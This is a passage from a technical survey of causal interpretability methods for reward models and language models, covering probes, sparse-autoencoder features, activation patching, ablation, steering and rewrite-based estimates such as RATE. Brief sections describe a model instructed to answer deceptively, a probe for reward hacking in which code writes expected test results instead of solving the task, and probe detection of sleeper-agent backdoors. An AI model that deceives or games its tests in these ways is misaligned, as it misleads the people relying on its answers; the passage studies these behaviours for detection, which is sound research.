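| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
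| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech gives the clearest positive result, with a gap of 28 points between the real and the random deletion. A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, but deleting them does no harm, which is a counterexample to the argument from decoding. The huge drop for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's state at random does nearly as much damage.

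The result for phrase boundaries applies to one layer and one task, in which BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends. BERT may also use the boundaries in earlier layers. The procedure deletes only what a linear probe can find, and Barez and colleagues note that a model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

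Deletion removes the mediator entirely, so the resulting loss of accuracy is not a natural indirect effect. Amnesic probing nevertheless tests what happens when the information a probe detects is removed, instead of how well the probe predicts. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy and the loss of accuracy after deletion were essentially uncorrelated, though six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

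### Which features carry a probe's effect

People often interpret a probe by listing the features that align best with its direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether those features drive the model's output. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". At layer 20, a truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, which they ranked in two ways. One ranking used |p·dᵢ|, the alignment between the probe direction p and feature i's direction dᵢ. The other used the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model between "True" and "False".

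Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large groups that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False".

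The shared features had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. But the gradient alone was a poor guide. In a comparison of groups of 16 features, the top features by gradient flipped 5.4% of answers, the top features by probe alignment flipped 6.1%, and the shared features flipped 12.1%. A feature can align well with a probe but rarely be active, or have a steep gradient that is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

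The paper's title is broader than its result. Deleting the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect behavior, but the attempt to pick out its important features from the weights alone failed. The flips had little to do with honesty. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers one main task, one model and one layer.

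Explanations of reward models can go wrong in the same way. A feature adds zᵢ(w·dᵢ) to a linear reward head's score, so a list of the features with the largest w·dᵢ may include many that are almost always off.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a probe for reward hacking in code, where a model writes the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 26% of the probe's signal, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activations. Researchers who test a concept through sparse features should first check that the features capture it.

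### How the fitting method changes the direction

A probe can also miss a direction that the model really uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to the way researchers fit regression probes. They describe the activations along uncorrelated axes, called principal components. The probe's weight on each axis is

weight = covariance with the concept / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

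where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of *regularization*, a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant axis has a little covariance with the concept by chance, and dividing by a very small variance turns it into a large weight. With 8,000 examples and a concept scaled to variance 1, an irrelevant axis with a standard deviation of 1 typically gets a weight of about 0.011. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the weight is about 11.

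Researchers probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people. They took the activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's activation, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's. For comparison, they also trained a direction on the outcomes of such swaps.

| Direction | Squared error in decoding | Squared error after the swap | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
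|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Regularized probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The ordinary probe decoded best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction was no better than doing nothing. The regularized probe decoded less well but cut the typical error after the swap from about 3.7 orders of magnitude to 2.7, which is still only partial control. Too much regularization made the results worse again.

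Testing a probe on held-out data does not always reveal that its direction is unusable for steering. Such a test would have exposed the bad probe in Llama, where decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, steering along the ordinary probe's direction had almost no effect, even though that probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the regularized probe's.

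The regularized probes had an advantage because Emneby and colleagues chose λ using the results of interventions. Their theory covers only probes for numerical quantities, whereas most concept probes sort texts into categories. The theory explains why an unregularized regression probe can fail, but it does not show that a regularized one will succeed.

### Measuring decoding and influence separately

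Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested the same concept directions for both decoding and influence. They studied facts such as "Paris is part of France" in four language models and five domains. A direction passed the decoding test if it identified the right category from the model's activations. For the influence test, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now assigned Germany a higher probability.

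Decoding accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98, and influence from 0.12 to 0.75. For organisms, Qwen3 14B had a decoding accuracy of 0.80 but an influence score of only 0.12, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 and 0.65. Chance is unlikely to explain either measure's results. Shuffling the correct categories reduced decoding accuracy to below 0.02 in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing the activations in random directions succeeded in about 0.1% of cases, compared with 56% for the concept directions. Directions learned in one domain often decoded categories in another, but they were much worse at changing the model's predictions there.

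Qwen3 14B must use some representation of the organism facts despite the low influence scores, because the test included only facts that it got right in a multiple-choice quiz. The scores are probably low because the directions that decode the category are not the ones the model relies on, or because the intervention was a poor way to change the category. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split between decoding and influence in two models that both interpret and generate images. Probes could decode spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but only deleting a direction from the pathway for generating them selectively harmed spatial reasoning.

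### Safety features in a reward model

All of these experiments used models that predict text or classify sentences. SAFER, a method from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looks for concepts inside reward models. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of responses, mostly concerned with safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations three-quarters of the way through each model. For each feature, they added up its activation over all chosen responses (A⁺) and all rejected ones (A⁻), and computed

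s = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

where C is the average of A⁺ + A⁻ across features. This constant keeps rare features from dominating. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores about 0.02. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating.

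The score s is a correlation between a feature and the labels in the dataset, and its formula does not include the reward model's output. A feature could therefore differ sharply between chosen and rejected responses without affecting the reward model's score.

Shi and colleagues next used the 32 features to find the pairs in which the chosen response looked much safer than the rejected one. They swapped the labels of those pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The results for the smaller model, with 5% of the labels swapped, were:

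| How they chose the pairs to swap | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's score margin | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

This experiment intervenes on the training data. It shows that the features are good at finding the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. GPT-4o-mini was much worse at choosing pairs, and swapping its choices left the safety score at 91.9. But a feature that only detected dangerous topics could find the same pairs as these features without affecting a score. The reverse experiment, removing the 4% of pairs that looked least safe, raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. That gain is harder to interpret because removing random pairs gave scores between 91.2 and 93.0.

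In a more direct test, reported in an appendix, the researchers multiplied one safety feature by five while the reward model was scoring responses. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. This is evidence that the feature can raise the score, but weaker evidence that it is specific to safety, because multiplying an inactive feature by five leaves it at zero. The researchers tested only one feature and did not compare it with a random one.

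### What probes are good for

Probes take little compute. A researcher can run the model once on each text, save the activations, and fit probes for dozens of concepts, whereas activation patching needs a new run for every component and pair. This makes probes useful for narrowing the search. Shi and colleagues could not have examined 16,384 features by hand, but 32 are few enough to test by intervention.

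Decoding is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger activates a hidden harmful policy. A direction made by subtracting averages detected the triggered behavior with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a detector works whether or not the direction causes the behavior. Similarly, a probe that reliably recognized false answers could flag them for review even if accuracy had no effect on the reward model's scores.

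A probe's failure can also be informative. The score of a linear reward head is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state. If no weighted sum of those numbers correlates with a concept over some set of answers, the score can't correlate with it on those answers either. The concept might still raise some scores and lower others, as confidence did in the earlier example of trivia and medical questions. A failure at an earlier layer is weaker evidence, because later layers can extract information that a linear probe misses. A probe can also fail because the dataset is small or the probe is badly fitted.

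Probes are a better guide to causes when researchers account for how active each feature is. Without using the model's answers, Tiwari and colleagues selected features by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on both alignment and activation. Removing the top 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 best-aligned features and almost as many as deleting the whole probe direction.

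## Changing activations inside a reward model

Researchers change a reward model's activations in three main ways. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on another response, *ablation* removes an activation or sets it to a constant, and *steering* adds a chosen vector to it. All three give causal evidence, but they estimate different effects, so a concept can appear to affect the score under one method but not under another.

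### What each procedure estimates

The invented example of the padded answer about leaves shows how the procedures differ. The model's accuracy reading rose from 1 for the original answer to 3 for the rewrite, and the score rose from 2 to 10.

| Procedure | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the original's reading into the rewrite | Score falls from 10 to 4 | Natural indirect effect, 6 |
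| Patch the rewrite's reading into the original | Score rises from 2 to 6 | Natural indirect effect, 4 |
| Set the rewrite's reading to zero | Score falls from 10 to 1 | Effect of deleting the reading, 9 |
| Fix both answers' readings at 2 | Gap between answers shrinks from 8 to 3 | Controlled direct effect, 3 |
| Add 1 to the original's reading | Score rises from 2 to 4 | Effect of one extra unit, 2 |

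Setting the reading to 0 removes nine points, more than the eight-point gap between the two answers, because neither answer has a reading of 0. Steering tests only whether the reading affects the score. An indirect effect also requires that the change in the answer changes the reading.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can go in either direction. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf's software library, "noising" copies an activation from the run on the rejected response into the run on the preferred one. If the score falls, the activation was *necessary* for the full score. "Denoising" does the reverse. If the score rises, the activation was *sufficient* to raise it, given everything else in the run on the rejected response.

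The two tests can disagree when components interact. Suppose components A and B are both on for the preferred response and off for the rejected one, and a researcher patches one at a time.

| Rule for a high score | Noising one component | Denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| Both must be on | Score falls | No change |
| Either is enough | No change | Score rises |

According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, an unchanged output means the relevant information lies elsewhere. But the example shows that the output can also stay the same when a component supplies half of what the score needs, or when the model holds a second copy of the information. A null result in one direction is therefore a reason to try the other.

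### Attribution against patching

A linear reward head adds up the layers' contributions, which allows a much faster measure than patching. A sublayer's *attribution* is the difference between what it adds to the preferred response's score and what it adds to the rejected one's. Nadaf needed about 10 seconds per pair to compute attributions, but about 30 minutes to patch all 64 attention and feed-forward sublayers of a 32-layer model. If attribution predicted the effects of patching, researchers could skip patching.

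Nadaf compared the two measures on about 695 pairs from RewardBench, using two eight-billion-parameter models. One was a Skywork model with a single reward head, and the other was ArmoRM, which combines 19 attribute scores. In both models, attribution ranked the last feed-forward sublayer among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. Nadaf then patched every sublayer, in the noising direction, for one pair from each of these categories and correlated the patching and attribution rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order.

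| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward sublayers had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The largest patching effects were at the start of the network, with 30.31 points for the first feed-forward sublayer, 11.53 for the second, and 6.09 for the first attention sublayer.

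Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance. This is a sound warning in general, but these six correlations are weak evidence of how large the problem is. Each comes from a single pair, as Nadaf acknowledges. The p-values, which go as low as 0.0002, treat the 64 sublayers of one calculation as the sample, so they don't indicate whether another pair would give similar correlations.

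The comparison may also be unfair to attribution, which counts only what a sublayer adds directly to the final token's state. Patching replaces the sublayer's output at every position that exists in both texts, and all later layers then use the replaced values. Patching an early layer is therefore nearly the same as swapping the input, so a large effect is expected and reveals little about where the model judges helpfulness. This explanation fits Skywork's correctness pair less well, since the largest patching effects there came from attention in layers 9 to 14.

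Some effects are also larger than a full swap of the two responses would produce. A full swap would change the score by the difference between the responses' scores, which averaged 6.4 points over Skywork's helpfulness pairs. An effect of 30.31 means that the patched run resembled neither response, unless this pair had an unusually large score difference.

Nadaf attributes the near-zero patching effects of the late sublayers to parallel paths that compensate for a missing sublayer, but a more likely cause is how the library handles texts of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its own activation, and patching the last sublayer has no effect. If the preferred response is shorter, its final token receives an activation from partway through the rejected response. Parallel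 paths can't explain the result for the last feed-forward sublayer, because only a normalization step and the reward head come after it, and neither can compensate for it. Replacing its output at the final token should therefore lower the score by roughly its attribution, 5.60 points.

For ArmoRM, both measures use the average of the 19 attribute directions, but the model's real score weights the attributes differently for each prompt. A fairer test would use many pairs of equal length, patch only the final token, and measure the change in the real score. Attribution and patching would then have to agree closely at the last sublayer, so the informative comparisons would be at earlier layers.

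The coefficients used to select sparse features have also been poor predictors of what interventions do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared these coefficients with the measured effects of steering along the same features. In four models, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and 21% to 50% of the coefficients had the opposite sign. A form of attribution came much closer to the steering effects, so attribution may be a better guide than Nadaf's correlations suggest.

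### Steering next to the reward head

Nadaf also ran a dose-response test, which measures how the score changes as a researcher adds more of a concept. Nadaf scaled each of the six concept directions to length 1, added α times the resulting vector v to the final token's state for six values of α between −2 and 2, and fitted a slope. The results for Skywork were:

| Concept | Cosine with reward head | Slope | Slope divided by cosine |
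|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column is almost constant. An appendix to Nadaf's paper explains why: by default, the library adds the vector at the final layer, right before the reward head. For a linear head,

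r(h + αv) − r(h) = α(w·v) = α‖w‖ cos(w, v)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The slope is the cosine times a constant, so the experiment measured the same quantity twice. The normalization step before the head changes the constant and can bend the line slightly, but it makes little difference for small steps.

A random direction with the same cosine would give the same straight line, but Nadaf takes the lines as a strong sign that the concepts are linear directions in the model. On ArmoRM, where the head is not a single fixed direction, the slopes were about 1% as large and the ratio varied between 0.05 and 0.10.

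The test also can't show that the model uses a concept when it scores real responses. Suppose every real response had the same value along the confidence direction. Adding the vector would still raise the score, but confidence would not explain why one response scored higher than another. To estimate an indirect effect, a researcher would have to measure the state's value along v when the wording is more confident, then set the original state's value along v to match. Adding the vector many layers earlier would at least test whether the later layers pass it on to the score.

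The directions may also not represent the concepts they are named for. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet adding either direction raises Skywork's score by a similar amount. Adding the verbosity direction also raises the score, but when Nadaf compared three answers with longer versions of the same content, Skywork scored the longer versions lower on average. Three pairs are weak evidence, but the steering results alone would have suggested that longer answers score higher.

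### Fixing neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), uses ablation to reduce bias. They measured five style features in 500 RewardBench examples: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words that a response takes from the prompt. For each feature, they selected the neurons whose last-token activations had the most positive and most negative rank correlations with it. When the reward model scores a new pair of responses, CIRM holds these neurons at their median values. These values are the same for both responses, so the difference between their scores estimates a controlled direct effect.

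The method fixes 21,500 neurons in GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters (1.7% of its neurons), but only 1,900 (0.085%) in FsfairX, the model from the example about leaves. The table compares CIRM with a simple length penalty, which subtracts one point for every 1,000 characters. The RM-Bench benchmark varies style separately from correctness. The correct response has the more elaborate style in its "easy" comparisons, and the wrong one does in its "hard" comparisons. All figures in the table are percentages.

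| Measure | GRM | GRM with CIRM | GRM with penalty | FsfairX | FsfairX with CIRM | FsfairX with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all pairs | 88.96 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 86.68 | 86.80 | 89.67 |
| RewardBench, better response is longer | 89.94 | 90.17 | 88.14 | 95.14 | 95.25 | 93.45 |
| RewardBench, better response is shorter | 89.34 | 89.42 | 90.99 | 77.93 | 78.02 | 85.12 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 86.68 | 86.18 | 84.00 | 88.43 | 88.95 | 82.39 |
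| RM-Bench, normal | 71.47 | 71.87 | 71.56 | 75.74 | 75.74 | 77.11 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 45.68 | 47.59 | 51.25 | 49.82 | 49.04 | 59.55 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 67.95 | 68.55 | 68.94 | 71.33 | 71.24 | 73.02 |
| Longer response preferred when labeling data | 54.85 | 51.71 | 25.65 | 63.19 | 63.35 | 41.11 |

The length penalty improves accuracy when the better response is short and worsens it when the better response is long. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids this trade-off, but for FsfairX that is probably because CIRM hardly changed anything. When the better response was shorter, CIRM raised accuracy by 0.09 points, or about one extra correct choice in 1,100 pairs. The length penalty raised it by 7.19 points on the same pairs, so there was plenty of length bias to remove.

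Holding the selected neurons fixed barely changed how often FsfairX preferred the longer response, which went from 63.19% to 63.35%. If these neurons carried most of the effect of length on the model's scores, that figure should have fallen. They correlate with length but don't appear to mediate much of its effect. CIRM did reverse the order of the two answers about leaves, with the true one now scoring −3.0625 and the false one −3.1250, but that example is not representative of the model's behavior across the dataset.

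The length penalty is evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show where the bias arises because it subtracts points after the model has finished scoring. It also overcorrects, since FsfairX with the penalty preferred the longer response only 41% of the time.

The result for FsfairX doesn't rule out neurons as mediators of length bias either. Shinoda and colleagues chose how many neurons to fix by searching for good accuracy on the 500 examples, which for length gave 1,000 neurons in FsfairX and 10,000 in GRM. In GRM, the preference for longer responses fell by three percentage points, which fits partial mediation. Fixing an equal number of random neurons would show whether the choice of neurons mattered. The median was also the fixed value that worked best on the benchmarks, and another value could give a different controlled direct effect.

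### Features chosen by changing only the format

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected features by comparing paired responses instead of by correlation. They wrote 500 pairs with the same words, one response with headings, bold text and other Markdown formatting and the other in plain text. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set ten of these features to zero in each of six reward models built on Llama 3.1.

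Deleting the features raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the better formatting, by an average of 7.3 points. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the easy comparisons, where formatting had helped the models choose correctly, and by 1.0 point where both responses had the same style. This pattern is expected if the features carry the effect of formatting. Sun and colleagues also showed that changing the format changes the features and that deleting the features changes the preferences, which is better evidence of mediation than a correlation between neurons and style.

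The size of the effect is less certain. The method replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In the layers Sun and colleagues used, this replacement alone moved the scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points. The effect of the ten features should therefore be measured against the reconstruction with every feature left in, not against the original model.

Sun and colleagues also subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations directly. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. In one Skywork model, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the easy comparisons and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the hard ones, so the model favored plain text almost regardless of content. In a linear network, subtracting the same vector from both responses would have shifted both scores equally and left accuracy unchanged, so the drop came from how later layers processed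 the shifted activations. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to format and content being entangled in the same directions.

### Removing a direction at the head

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, intervened as late as possible. They estimated a direction p from the difference between two sets of responses, such as verbose and concise correct answers to the same mathematics problems, and removed it from the final state before the reward head. For a linear head and a direction of length 1, the new score is

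r′ = w·(h − (p·h)p) + b = (w − (w·p)p)·h + b

Deleting the direction from the state gives the same scores as deleting it from the head's weights. Every response then has a value of zero along p, so the difference between two responses' scores is a controlled direct effect. No later layer can compensate for the edit or produce abnormal outputs because of it.

Removing the length direction from an older reward model based on DeBERTa lowered the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. The direction therefore accounted for most of that model's association between length and score. Some newer models had the opposite bias and penalized verbose correct answers, and the same method reduced this penalty. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the removal.

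Another direction captured expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and removing the direction made the drop smaller.

The method failed for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, an AllenAI reward model preferred the response that agreed with the user on 58% of questions it could otherwise get right. Removing an agreement direction could not lower this rate without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues infer that the direction also carries useful information. An agreement concept could therefore mediate the model's scores and still be a poor target for removal.

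### Backup pathways

If ablating a concept leaves the score unchanged, the model may have another way to produce the same result. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers removed an attention layer from a language model recalling facts, and later layers made up for some of the loss. It is then unclear whether to credit the removed layer or the later ones that compensate for it. Mueller and colleagues relate such cases to *preemption*, where a backup cause has an effect only once the main cause is gone.

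Compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in models of many sizes and from several families, but it only partly made up for the loss of the attention heads studied. Ablation will therefore often understate a component's role without hiding it completely.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces much of the apparent compensation to counterweights that are already active in the intact model, rather than to a response to damage. Suppose component A adds three points for an accurate answer, while component B reads A's output and subtracts one. Removing A lowers the score by two points instead of three. B has only stopped subtracting, though it seems to have repaired a third of the damage. Patching gives the correct total effect of A, two points, and attribution overstates it. On a standard test in which a language model must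 predict the right name in a sentence, all seven attention heads that fitted this account were counterweights.

After a null result, researchers usually test more than one component and more than one direction. They can ablate a whole group of components, remove the main components and check whether the suspected backups then matter more, or use denoising, which can detect a component even when a second one would have been enough. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering to ablation because a concept may be split across several features, and because the model can recover at one token what a researcher deleted at another. It steers each feature in both directions to find out what the feature promotes and what it suppresses.

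Redundancy might explain the null result for FsfairX. If so, fixing more of the neurons that correlate with length should eventually weaken the model's preference for long responses. This test would again need a comparison with equally large random groups of neurons.

### Unnatural activations

An intervention can also put the model in a state that no response would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the center, even though each coordinate came from a natural state. Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention, including sparse autoencoders, and found such shifts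 in all three.

Some shifts are harmless, such as a change to the final state that is perpendicular to w. Shifts in earlier layers can be harmful because an unnatural state there can activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that has four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units. A score above zero means class A. The third unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for every natural state. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

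| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B state after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B state after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering succeeds both times, but for the first class B state it works only through the third unit, which no natural member of either class activates. A researcher who looked only at the scores would think the intervention had reproduced the network's normal way of recognizing class A.

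An unnatural state can also appear harmless in one test but change the output in another. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. Checking every context is not feasible.

A partial remedy is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* fits a multivariate normal distribution to each component's activations on ordinary responses and computes the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average scaled by the spread in each direction. By default, it flags distances above 2. That cutoff makes sense for a single number, but typical distances grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. For a normal distribution with 4,096 dimensions, the width of these models' activations, ordinary samples lie about 64 units from the average. A cutoff of 2 would flag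 practically all of them, so researchers need to set the cutoff using natural activations that they did not use to fit the distribution.

Nadaf's library then labels a flagged patch "harmless" if it changes the score by less than 10% of the original gap and "pernicious" otherwise. But a true mediator should have a large effect, so this rule would treat a successful test as evidence against the concept. A small effect doesn't guarantee that a patch is harmless either, because some changes appear only in other contexts. The distance is more useful as a warning that a result needs confirmation from another kind of intervention.

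Researchers can also keep the activations closer to natural ones from the start. Grant and colleagues modified a method that learns which part of a state to swap. They added a penalty for results that differ from natural states with the intended values. In a synthetic task, this reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

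*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated states. Another check is to rewrite the response and run the model on it without patching. The activations then come from a real text, although the rewrite may change more than the intended concept.

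## Changing an attribute of the response text

The simplest causal test of a reward model is to rewrite a response so that one attribute changes, such as its length or accuracy, and compare the two scores. This requires only the scores, not access to the model's activations. An *attribute* here is a property of the text, whereas the accuracy reading in the earlier examples is part of the model's internal state. Changing the attribute may change the reading, but this test alone doesn't show whether it did.

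### Why existing responses give a different answer

A cheaper approach is to sort existing responses by the attribute and subtract the average scores:

naive estimate = (average score with the attribute) − (average score without it)

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative responses also contain more typos. The naive estimate of sentiment's effect on the score then includes the effect of the typos, so it can be large even if the reward model ignores sentiment. Collecting more responses of the same kind doesn't remove this bias.

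They demonstrated the problem with DistilBERT, a classifier that, like a reward model, turns a text into a number. The number measures how positive the text is, so length should hardly matter. They built eleven datasets of about 9,000 IMDb film reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly from one dataset to the next, although the classifier stayed the same.

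### Rewriting twice

The quantity that Reber and colleagues want is the *average treatment effect*:

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here y(1) and y(0) are two versions of one response to the prompt x, identical except that only y(1) has the attribute. Separate averages are also defined for responses that originally had the attribute and for those that lacked it. The two averages can differ because making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower its score more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises its score.

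Only one version of each response exists, so GPT-4o writes the other, with instructions to change only the attribute. It also makes other changes. For example, it nearly always corrects typos, whichever attribute it was told to change. Comparing the original's score with the rewrite's therefore counts the effect of those corrections as part of the attribute's effect.

RATE has GPT-4o rewrite the response a second time, back to the original value of the attribute, and compares the two rewrites. If Re(y, w) is the result of rewriting y to have attribute value w, the estimate for a response that had the attribute is

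R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a response that lacked it

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

GPT-4o has rewritten both texts in each comparison, so typos have probably been corrected in both. The final estimate is the average over all responses.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that did. FsfairX, the reward model from the leaves example, gave these scores to two of the reviews:

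| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive estimate is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. With one rewrite, the two reviews give −2.0 and 0, an average of −1.0. With two rewrites, they give 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. The second review also shows how an unwanted change can cancel. It began "My girlfriend", which the first rewrite changed to "An ex-girlfriend" and the second to "My ex-girlfriend". RATE compares the two rewrites, and both say "ex-girlfriend".

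Across the full set of reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

### Estimates for real attributes

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. They graph the results and also print sample texts with scores from ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 attribute ratings. There are far too few samples to estimate an effect reliably, but the three estimates calculated from them show the same pattern as the full results.

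| Sample | Attribute | Naive | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight answers to lay questions | Greater length | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Ten chatbot responses | Positive sentiment | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

The naive method overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness and understated the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also compared FsfairX with a newer model from the company NCSOFT, meant to correct FsfairX's biases. By RATE's estimate, the newer model improved on length less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

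The success of the length penalty on FsfairX is compatible with this, because subtracting points for length also offsets whatever tends to accompany length, such as extra detail or formatting. But RATE can understate the effect of length if the second rewrite doesn't fully undo the first. One of the eight answers was a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, and GPT-4o added explanations when it lengthened the list. The second rewrite, which was meant to shorten it again, still explained that the drives suit compact devices, which the original had not mentioned.

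### When the errors don't cancel

RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes come from the same distribution whichever way GPT-4o rewrites the text. Let e₁ be the average number of points these changes add when GPT-4o introduces the attribute, and e₀ the number when it removes the attribute. Both of RATE's formulas then give

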